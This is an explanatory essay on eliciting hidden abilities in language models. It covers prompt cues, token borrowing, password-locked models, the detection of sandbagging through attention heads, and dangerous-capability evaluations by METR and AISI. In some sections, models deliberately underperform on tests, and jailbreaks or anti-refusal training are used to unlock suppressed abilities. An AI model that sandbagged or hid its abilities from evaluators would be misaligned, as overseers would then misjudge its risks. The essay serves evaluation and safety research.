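The short run raised the lenient score by 3.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. An evaluator who used only the strict score would conclude that the model's ability had more than tripled. In one typical case, the model got the answer 7 both before and after training, but put it in the tags only after training. The long run also improved the answers themselves, raising the lenient score by 10.8 points, a little under a third of the rise in the strict score.

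Du and colleagues found that changing the model's activations could replace the short training run. They identified features that training had strengthened, most of which responded to things like paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, and added them to the untrained model's activations. This raised its strict score to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's.

Worked examples in the prompt can also produce some of the improvement that reinforcement learning does. In another of Du and colleagues' comparisons, examples raised a base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder, competition-style problems, examples raised the score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain on the school problems seems to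 have come from getting the model to attempt the task properly, while the competition problems seem to have needed something more. Examples can help with reasoning as well as format, so these figures don't separate the two as cleanly as the strict and lenient scores do.

### Two opening tokens

Some gains don't depend on rewarding correct answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rulin Shao and others in which randomly assigned rewards improved some models' reasoning. Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right, so they can't teach mathematics. Shao and others think the training strengthened useful habits that the models had already learned in pretraining. Before crediting a gain to rewarding correct answers, researchers should therefore check that random rewards don't produce it too.

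Wang, Dravid and colleagues' own experiment involved no training. They prefilled the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. In one problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of a school, and the task is to find the total number of students. When the response began with "Answer", Olmo-3-7B immediately gave the wrong answer, 1002. When it began with "Okay", the model reasoned for a few hundred tokens and correctly answered 1251.

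To find a good opening, they collected the 20 that the model was most likely to use on 30 practice problems. They had it write 16 responses to each problem with each opening, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. They never used the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the winner was a full stop followed by a blank line, and then "Okay". (The prompt had ended without a full stop, so the first token finished its last sentence.) These are the pass@1 scores, with the last column giving the scores of versions trained by reinforcement learning alone:

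| | No cue | With the cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42% | 78% | 75% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12% | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10% | 30% | 27% |

The cue was the same two tokens at the start of all of a model's responses, so it can't have supplied the solutions. Olmo-3-7B must already have been able to solve most of MATH-500. Even without the cue, it solved 94% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the cue raised this only to 95%.

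Several other openings worked about as well, including some variants of "Alright" and the full stop and blank line without "Okay". But the choice of opening mattered, since ten random ones scored between 27% and 47%. Some openings made responses much longer but scored lower than no cue, so extra length doesn't explain the gain. Reinforcement learning seems to improve accuracy in the same way, by making effective openings more likely. It raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B would begin with the cue from 14% to 65%. When the base model continued from an opening that the trained model had written, it was about as accurate as the trained model.

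The cue works because of the model's training data. The last part of Olmo-3-7B's training as a base model included many computer-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this material and repeated a shortened version of that training. When given "Chicken" as the opening, the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. The latter model responded to one problem by generating another about chicken nuggets. They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step".

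This is a very clear case of a model having an ability that a prompt fails to trigger. But it doesn't show that models learn to reason from ordinary text. Olmo-3-7B's base training had already included thousands of examples of the behaviour that the cue brought out, so reinforcement learning didn't have to teach it to reason. Wang, Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be especially strong in models trained on such examples. They found no cue that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave no recognisable answer in 94% of its responses to the same prompt.

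Prompts can also hide a trained model's knowledge. After reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 scored 90% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training and 54% with another sensible prompt. Adding the cue to the second prompt raised its score to 92%. An evaluator using only the second prompt, without the cue, would have measured a gain of about 8 points from reinforcement learning, compared with about 20 points using the first prompt.

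### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much one opening word could help on harder problems. They used 120 AIME problems and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. After reinforcement learning, this model began its solutions with "Alright", so they made the base model start with the same word, which recovered 35% of the gain from training.

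They then let the trained model intervene throughout the solution. At every step, both models read the text so far. If they agreed on the most probable next token, the base model chose a token by ordinary sampling. If they disagreed, the trained model's preferred token went into the text, and the base model had to continue from there. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain:

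| How the solution was written | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The third row controls for the effect of taking the most probable token instead of sampling, which can help by itself because it avoids unlucky choices. Here it added only 1.5 points, and the trained model's choices added another 3.7. The base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across separate runs, so the 3.2-point gain from "Alright" is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

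Simple rules could not replace the trained model. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, often before checking its work, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at a type of position where the two models often differed, its score fell to 4.5%. So the benefit depends on stopping to check at the right moment, or on choices unrelated to checking.

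This seems to contradict the finding that two tokens could match reinforcement learning. The difficulty of the problems explains some of the difference. In Wang, Dravid and colleagues' results, the cue recovered all of the gain for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500 but only about half on AIME 2024. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the cue recovered the full gain for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, though that test has only 30 problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also allowed much shorter responses, and they took their opening word from the trained model without searching for the best one.

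Wang, Dravid and colleagues had also found that their trained and untrained models differed most in the first two tokens and only slightly after that. But slight differences can add up. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the 4% that were borrowed come to roughly 250 tokens per solution.

### Do borrowed tokens reveal an ability or supply one?

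Arguably, the borrowed tokens only revealed what the base model could already do. It wrote 96% of each solution itself, and it had to understand each borrowed token well enough to continue from it. On the hardest problems where borrowing worked, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Over 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

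But 250 replacement tokens can carry enough information to specify an answer. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, and ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The trained model made far more choices than that, and it made them after reading the solution so far. About 2% of the replacements on those hardest problems changed a number, or roughly five per successful solution, and correcting one number can decide whether an answer is right.

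Suppose a grandmaster watches an amateur play a 50-move game and overrules two of the moves. The amateur chose 96% of the moves, but we wouldn't conclude that the amateur could play like a grandmaster, because knowing which two moves to overrule is itself a large part of the skill.

"Alright" is the same for every problem, so it contains no information about the problem, and whatever it recovers must already have been in the model. The borrowed tokens depend on the problem and could be supplying part of the solution. So the first 35% of the gain is good evidence of an existing ability, while the rest could come from either an existing ability or the content of the borrowed tokens.

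As further controls, researchers could stop the trained model from changing numbers and measure how much of the gain remains, or take tokens from a model trained with random rewards. If those tokens helped as much, the gain would have to come from habits that such training strengthens, since random rewards couldn't have taught the model which solutions were right.

The combined system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than either model alone. Zhang, Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained model's choices are useful even without its loss of variety, but they note that it doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could never have found. The lead over the base model is uncertain, since its 95% interval just includes zero.

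The scores depend only on the final answers, so luck may have contributed to all of them. A model that could solve half of the problems and guessed uniformly at the others would score about 61% at k = 256, almost the same as the base and trained models. The combined system also gave more varied answers than the trained model, which would make lucky guesses more likely. Reading the reasoning behind the rarest successes, as Yue and colleagues did, would show how much luck contributed.

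### When better steps make a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can create a new ability by strengthening old ones. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model could already do every step before training, but the whole problem was practically out of reach, and now the model will often solve it in a few attempts.

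They tested this with made-up systems of algebra that could not have appeared in any training text. The models practised only single operations, and the tests required two to five in a row. A model's success on longer problems correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Small error rates compounded in the same way to cause failures on the Tower of Hanoi, but here it was improvements on single steps that compounded, leading to more success on longer problems.

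Whether the result is a new ability depends on how many failed attempts count as inability. Wang, Li and colleagues treat a model as unable to solve a problem if it fails 128 times in a row. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts would fail all 128 about 73% of the time. Given 1,024 attempts, the same model would succeed at least once about 92% of the time, and Yue and colleagues would then say that it had the ability before training. Both descriptions fit the same model, so its success rates on the steps and on the whole problem, before and after training, are more informative.

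The training also made the models worse at some problems, including some single operations, because it rewards a higher average without protecting any particular skill. So a model that fails a problem after reinforcement learning may still have learned the skill in pretraining, and testing the base model on the same problem can help check this.

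## Abilities hidden on purpose: testing the elicitation methods

Nobody found an opening that got Llama-3.1-8B to reason about mathematics the way "Okay" did for Olmo-3-7B. Either the model lacked the ability or the researchers missed an opening that would have worked. When an elicitation method fails on an ordinary model, we can't tell which explanation is right, because we don't already know whether the model has the ability.

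Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They take a model that is good at a task and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without using the password. The score with the password shows what a perfect elicitation method would achieve, so the share of the ability that a method recovers is

$$\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{score without the password}}{\text{score with the password}-\text{score without the password}}$$

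If a locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, a method that raises the score to 40% has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability.

### How many demonstrations it takes

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model, such as Pythia-1B.

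Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask a model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. The password is reasonable because it is the same for every problem, so it can't contain any solutions.

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice answer is one of four letters, so it contains at most 2 bits of information and is easy to memorise, whereas many parts of a page of code show the model what a good answer looks like.

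The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell far short of their own scores with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Good demonstrations could also fail to recover the full score if the model had trouble imitating them. Fine-tuning on reference explanations of coding mistakes left a large gap to the score with the password, but most of it disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

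Recovery also extended well beyond the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from one area and tested the model on others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one branch or difficulty level worked as well on the rest as demonstrations drawn from the whole set. A model locked on both coding and mathematics recovered both after training on only one. On MMLU, recovery varied by subject. Fine-tuning usually worked even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

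Fine-tuning the locked models on the weak model's own answers should have taught them nothing, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A little of the recovery may therefore come from training disturbing the lock, whatever the demonstrations contain, but the effect was too small to explain the main results.

### When rewards find nothing to reward

Sometimes evaluators have no good demonstrations but can tell whether an answer is right. Greenblatt and colleagues tested several kinds of reinforcement learning for this situation. In the simplest, called expert iteration, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times.

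Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability on coding and explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any right answers to reinforce. It also couldn't recover the abilities of models that produced random tokens without the password. It often worked faster after some fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations, which gave the model more successes to learn from.

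The mathematics result is useful because the model definitely had the ability. The same model solved far more of the problems when given the password. With an ordinary model, an evaluator could easily have taken the failed training as a sign that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods. Besides ordinary password-locked models, the researchers made models with a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind an answer. They tested the models on programming problems and on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

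Prompting methods recovered the hidden knowledge on the multiple-choice questions under both kinds of lock, while activation steering failed. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning worked against the tougher lock. In their forum summary of *The Elicitation Game*, the researchers report that the successful fine-tuning included "anti-refusal training", which they suggest when good demonstrations aren't available. Combining methods generally helped. The researchers recommend fine-tuning where possible, and otherwise combining worked examples with prefilling.

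The tasks probably differ because of the length of their answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to produce one correct letter, and a prefilled opening leaves little else to write before it. A program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row, so the lock has many more chances to take effect again.

A newer comparison complicates the advice to prefer fine-tuning. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They looked at attention heads, the units in each layer of a language model that move information between tokens.

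One study gave four models the same 400 questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one giving the model a reason to answer wrongly. It treated two attention heads as connected if their activity varied together from question to question, and sorted the heads into groups with many internal connections. When the models were sandbagging (answering wrongly on purpose), heads had fewer connections within their own groups. This happened for all four models and with all four grouping methods.

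They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and it lowered performance by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was not sandbagging. The random heads are an important control because any damage to a model might interfere with its sandbagging.

A stronger version of the method trains a small number of parameters attached to the chosen heads. The table compares this version with other methods on locked versions of a Mistral model. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added parameters, and the noise method randomly changes all the model's parameters.

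| Accuracy after elicitation | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning (all parameters) | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training the chosen heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

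On both password-locked models, prefilling and worked examples easily beat ordinary fine-tuning. This may be partly because fine-tuning had too few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues had 400 questions for all their training and tuning, and some of their comparisons used as few as four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results also varied widely from run to run. The password-locked base model averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so an evaluator who fine-tuned it only once could have got a much lower score by chance.

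No method did best everywhere. When a prompt made the models sandbag, five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73%, higher than fine-tuning did. The same method lowered Mistral-24B's score from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who used only worked examples would have badly underestimated Mistral-24B, which scored 68% after full fine-tuning.

Some of the scores were also suspiciously low before any elicitation. Llama-3.3-70B, when prompted to sandbag, got 6.5% on a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, where guessing would get about 25%. If the model chose one of the options each time, it must have been able to identify many of the right answers in order to avoid them.

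### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

Researchers know that a locked model had the ability before they started, whereas an ordinary model might have learned the task from fine-tuning.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose that training elicits an ability when it makes more common a behaviour the model could already produce within a realistic budget of attempts and computation, and creates one when it makes new behaviour possible within that budget. They argue that neither the size of the gain nor the type of training can settle which has happened.

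Elicitation in this sense can look dramatic. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the best outcome under such a penalty satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Here p₀ is a response's probability before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model can give only two answers to a problem, and the wrong one is 1,000 times as probable as the right one. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Training raises the model's accuracy from 0.1% to 13% with β at 0.2, and to 96% with β at 0.1. In both cases, training only changes how often the model gives an answer it could already give.

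But counting successes before training can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked mathematics models produced very few right answers without the password, so an evaluator sampling their answers might have concluded that the ability was out of reach and that later fine-tuning had created it. Li and Liu accept that what counts as within reach depends on the sampling method and the amount of computation allowed, and the locked models show that it also depends on the prompt.

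One useful control is to give the same training to a model that never had the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment contains a rough version of this control. Before using Pythia-1B as their weak model, they fine-tuned it on the strong model's solutions to a tenth of the problems, about 1,250 in mathematics. It was still very bad at mathematics, while the locked models recovered most of their ability from a handful of demonstrations. But the comparison isn't fair, because Pythia-1B is much smaller and might learn more slowly in general. A better control would use two copies of the same model, only one of which had learned the skill.

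Another control is to test the model on items unrelated to the training examples. Coding demonstrations can't teach a model competition mathematics, so when training on them recovered the locked mathematics ability, the model must already have had that ability.

This control is just as useful when nobody knows what the model can do. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to elicit latent abilities in ordinary models by training a small extra network to strengthen some of a model's neurons, by amounts that depended on the question. With networks trained on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, all seven models scored 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points higher on other MMLU-Pro questions.

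The gains mostly shrank on other tests. The model with the largest gain, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 2.3 points lower on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Only two of the seven models improved on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks. Six improved by 2.5 to 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, but that test has only 198 hard science questions, so a gain of 5 points is about ten more right answers.

Most of the improvement was on questions similar to the training material, so the extra network may have learned something about that kind of question. But elicitation could also produce this pattern, because several of the models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and had little room to improve, and a method might bring out one ability without affecting others.

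### Counting parameters

The first section suggested judging fine-tuning by the amount of training data. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the number of parameters trained. The researchers trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters and measured how much this closed the gap between the model before fine-tuning and a fully fine-tuned one.

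Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased. This pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

These are tiny numbers for models with billions of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 bytes, or about two sentences of text. That is far too little to teach a model mathematics, though it might be enough to tell it what kind of answer to give. But 10,000 parameters can store 20,000 bytes, or roughly 3,000 words, which could include a fair amount of instruction. So the first half of the gain is much stronger evidence of elicitation than the rest.

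However, a gain from training may not be evidence of a hidden skill at solving the problems. Much of it can come from learning the right format, as the experiments on answer tags in mathematics showed. A few dozen parameters might be enough to learn a format, and separate strict and lenient scores would help to check whether that explains the gain.

### Counting bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much the model learns from its training data, in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprised it is by the right answer. An answer to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a certain answer costs nothing and a blind guess among four options costs 2 bits. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

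$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer y_i to question x_i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new questions. EDL, the excess description length, is roughly how much useful information the model learned from the training data.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and both finish at 0.2 bits. One suddenly catches on after ten questions, while the other improves steadily throughout:

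| | Catches on after 10 questions | Improves steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the answers during training | 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 bits | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 bits |
| Cost for the finished model | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| EDL | 18 bits | 900 bits |

An evaluator who tested these models only before and after training would see no difference between them. The EDL shows that one needed 50 times as much information to reach the same standard, which suggests it was learning something new.

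The way EDL grows with the size of the training set also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, it rises at first, because a new skill may have several parts, and learning some of them makes later examples more useful. Learning the answer format can cause a misleading bump early on, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

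They checked this measure in two ways. When they shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn, EDL fell to almost zero. They also ran the comparison missing from the Pythia-1B case, by teaching a model a skill such as multiplication before fine-tuning it on a task that used the skill. The task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information thresholds they measured fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The task was the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain the change.

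This is the best evidence that the measure detects whether the model already had the skill. A later paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports the same contrast between elicitation and teaching in arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. A few bits from a single example often brought out much of a model's best performance.

A low EDL can still mislead when there is no such comparison. If the right option is always the longest, a model can learn that rule from a few examples without any hidden knowledge of the subject. EDL measures how much the model's predictions improved but doesn't show how the model made them. The measure also depends on the training method, and so far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

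If fine-tuning doesn't improve a model's predictions at all, EDL will be about zero, so it also can't show whether the model has no hidden ability or has one that the training missed.

### Planted and natural gaps

A planted gap may be easier to close than a natural one. Fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes to a model, and another round can undo them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that applied a series of simple functions to four numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning, though they still needed fairly few.

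The larger locked models had also just been trained to do the task at full strength, so the ability may have been unusually easy to elicit. In the chess experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo, where nobody had hidden an ability on purpose, thousands of fine-tuning examples in one prompt format failed to bring out the way of playing that another format brought out.

But a natural gap can be easier to close by prompting, because nobody has trained the model to hide the ability. Changing one question got GPT-4 to commit to an answer about social blunders. In contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU models had learned to answer badly even with a correct worked example in the prompt. Prompting could therefore rank higher on natural gaps, and fine-tuning lower.

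Locks also vary in strength. A commenter on the forum summary of *The Elicitation Game*, who had worked on earlier locked models, wrote that the new locks seemed much weaker. The commenter's team had found that worked examples and a simple jailbreak (a prompt meant to get past a model's training) had no effect on their locked mathematics model. Prompting may therefore have succeeded in the newer study partly because its locks were weaker.

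All this limits what an evaluator can conclude when elicitation fails, which matters most in safety decisions. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and uses a method that recovers 80% of planted abilities. If the method works equally well on natural gaps and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If it works on only 40% of natural gaps, the chance falls only to about 38%. Nobody knows the success rate on natural gaps, because measuring it would require knowing which models have the ability.

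## Safety evaluations: deciding that a model cannot do something

OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 and treated all of them as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. According to its safety report for the release, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of them reached that level in AI self-improvement. OpenAI based its safeguards on these results, so the safeguards depended partly on what the models had failed to do.

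In the earlier disputes, underestimating a model mostly led to a mistaken claim about how language models work. In a safety evaluation, if a model fails a test of a dangerous ability because of a poor prompt, its developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. Overestimating a model can delay a useful product or block legitimate users, but a developer can loosen safeguards later, whereas it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Developers also have a commercial reason to welcome low scores on these tests, unlike on ordinary benchmarks.

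One response is to treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the level above "High". A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. To rule that out, evaluators need evidence that the model would still fail under a better test.

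### Failures that are easy to fix

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidance on such failures. The aim is to measure the abilities "accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR reasons that someone might steal a model and fine-tune it, that users will try many prompts, and that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail one particular test.

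Evaluators first give the model some training in following instructions and using tools. They let it reason before acting, and provide a command line and a way to keep track of long tasks. They then run it on practice tasks, fix what they can, and move on to the final test. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Examples | What evaluators do about it on the final test |
|---|---|---|
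| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the slip and let the model continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and then leave it as a failure |

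This sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them, which isn't quite the same as whether the model has the concept. Missing knowledge such as today's date counts as spurious because the same few lines in every prompt would supply it, while a missing fact that matters for only one task counts as real. Greenblatt and colleagues' rule for what counts as a reasonable prompt was similar. METR also counts a bad habit as spurious only if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it. Otherwise, an expert could keep correcting the model until the expert was doing the task.

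The treatment of spurious failures can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 20 runs, refuses in 5, crashes in 3 because of a bug, and makes real errors in the other 6:

| Treatment of the 8 spurious failures | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Exclude them | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20, or 70% |

METR allows the last option, which makes it harder to miss a dangerous ability. But a model that never succeeded and refused 8 times would score 40% without having shown any ability. Rerunning the tasks costs more but gives a better answer.

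METR asks evaluators to read every run that fell short of the best score, describe why the model failed, and declare that they know of no "easy ways the model performance could be dramatically improved". Ideally, another team then tries to improve the score. Low scores on easy tasks may mean the elicitation went wrong. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, since good elicitation should get the same score with or without the password.

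METR had not tried the full procedure when it published the guidance, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In its notes on the guidance, METR accepts that the procedure can underestimate a model's abilities if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a distinct failure, and overestimate them if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

### Refusals, tools and budgets

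Refusals are especially misleading failures because newer models may refuse more. When OpenAI tested attempts to get past models' refusals to help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose Astra succeeded on every request it didn't refuse, and Sol succeeded on half of those it didn't refuse. Astra would then score 8.5% and Sol 20.5%, so the more capable model would look less dangerous. Refusal rates will differ on other requests, but the same reversal could happen.

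Evaluators therefore prefer a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow requests without refusing harmful ones. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside evaluators at least this version, with no filters on its inputs or outputs. Leaving refusals out of the score works less well, because a cautious model may also give a vague answer when it could have given a precise one.

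The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own checklist for testing a model at its best, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep tuning material separate from the final test. They should also fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and keep "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance". AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Two evaluators who put in different amounts of effort could therefore get results for the same model that look as if they came from two different generations of model.

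Results also depend on how much computation a model can use in each attempt. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes which tasks AI agents can solve and how fast AI appears to be progressing.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers elicitation. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its evaluators. The methods, which include adjusting prompts, tools, computation and fine-tuning, should match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and the ways the developer expects others to use it. Signing is optional, and according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025),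 companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for these models became enforceable in August 2026.

The "state of the art" standard is hard to check because the best elicitation method varied so much between models and tasks in the last section. The Future of Life Institute also compared eight companies' reports on their tests and found examples of flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts can reveal an ability that is only moderately unreliable, but they would usually miss one that works 2% of the time.

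### What an earlier model's failures had shown

In November and December 2026, AISI had an unusually good opportunity to reconsider a failed test. The test in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) uses a simulated company network with strong security. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks but not into this one. The models had to take control of a protected part of the network without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

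| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Refusals probably don't explain Sol's failures, because AISI disabled the cybersecurity safeguards of all three models (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). When every model fails a test, evaluators have to consider that the task may be impossible or that the scoring may not recognise a success. The two Astra models solved this test, which rules out both explanations and makes Sol's failures more informative than they were at the time.

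Sol had general hacking ability. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. On short, separate tasks, the gap between Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was fairly small. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both.

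Small differences like these can add up over a long attack, as small error rates did on the Tower of Hanoi, though less so if the model can retry a failed step. Sol may also have lacked a specific skill. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. Unreliability would be the better explanation if Sol's attempts broke down in different places, but if they always stopped at the same obstacle, Sol probably lacked a skill it needed there.

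The number of failed attempts also matters. Twelve failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail 12 times in a row more than half the time. At $168 per attempt, an attacker using that model would get one success for about $3,400 on average. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so repeated attempts may be less useful to an attacker than this calculation suggests.

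The time limit could have changed the verdict on the newer models too. With a limit of 15 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed about half of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra at least half.

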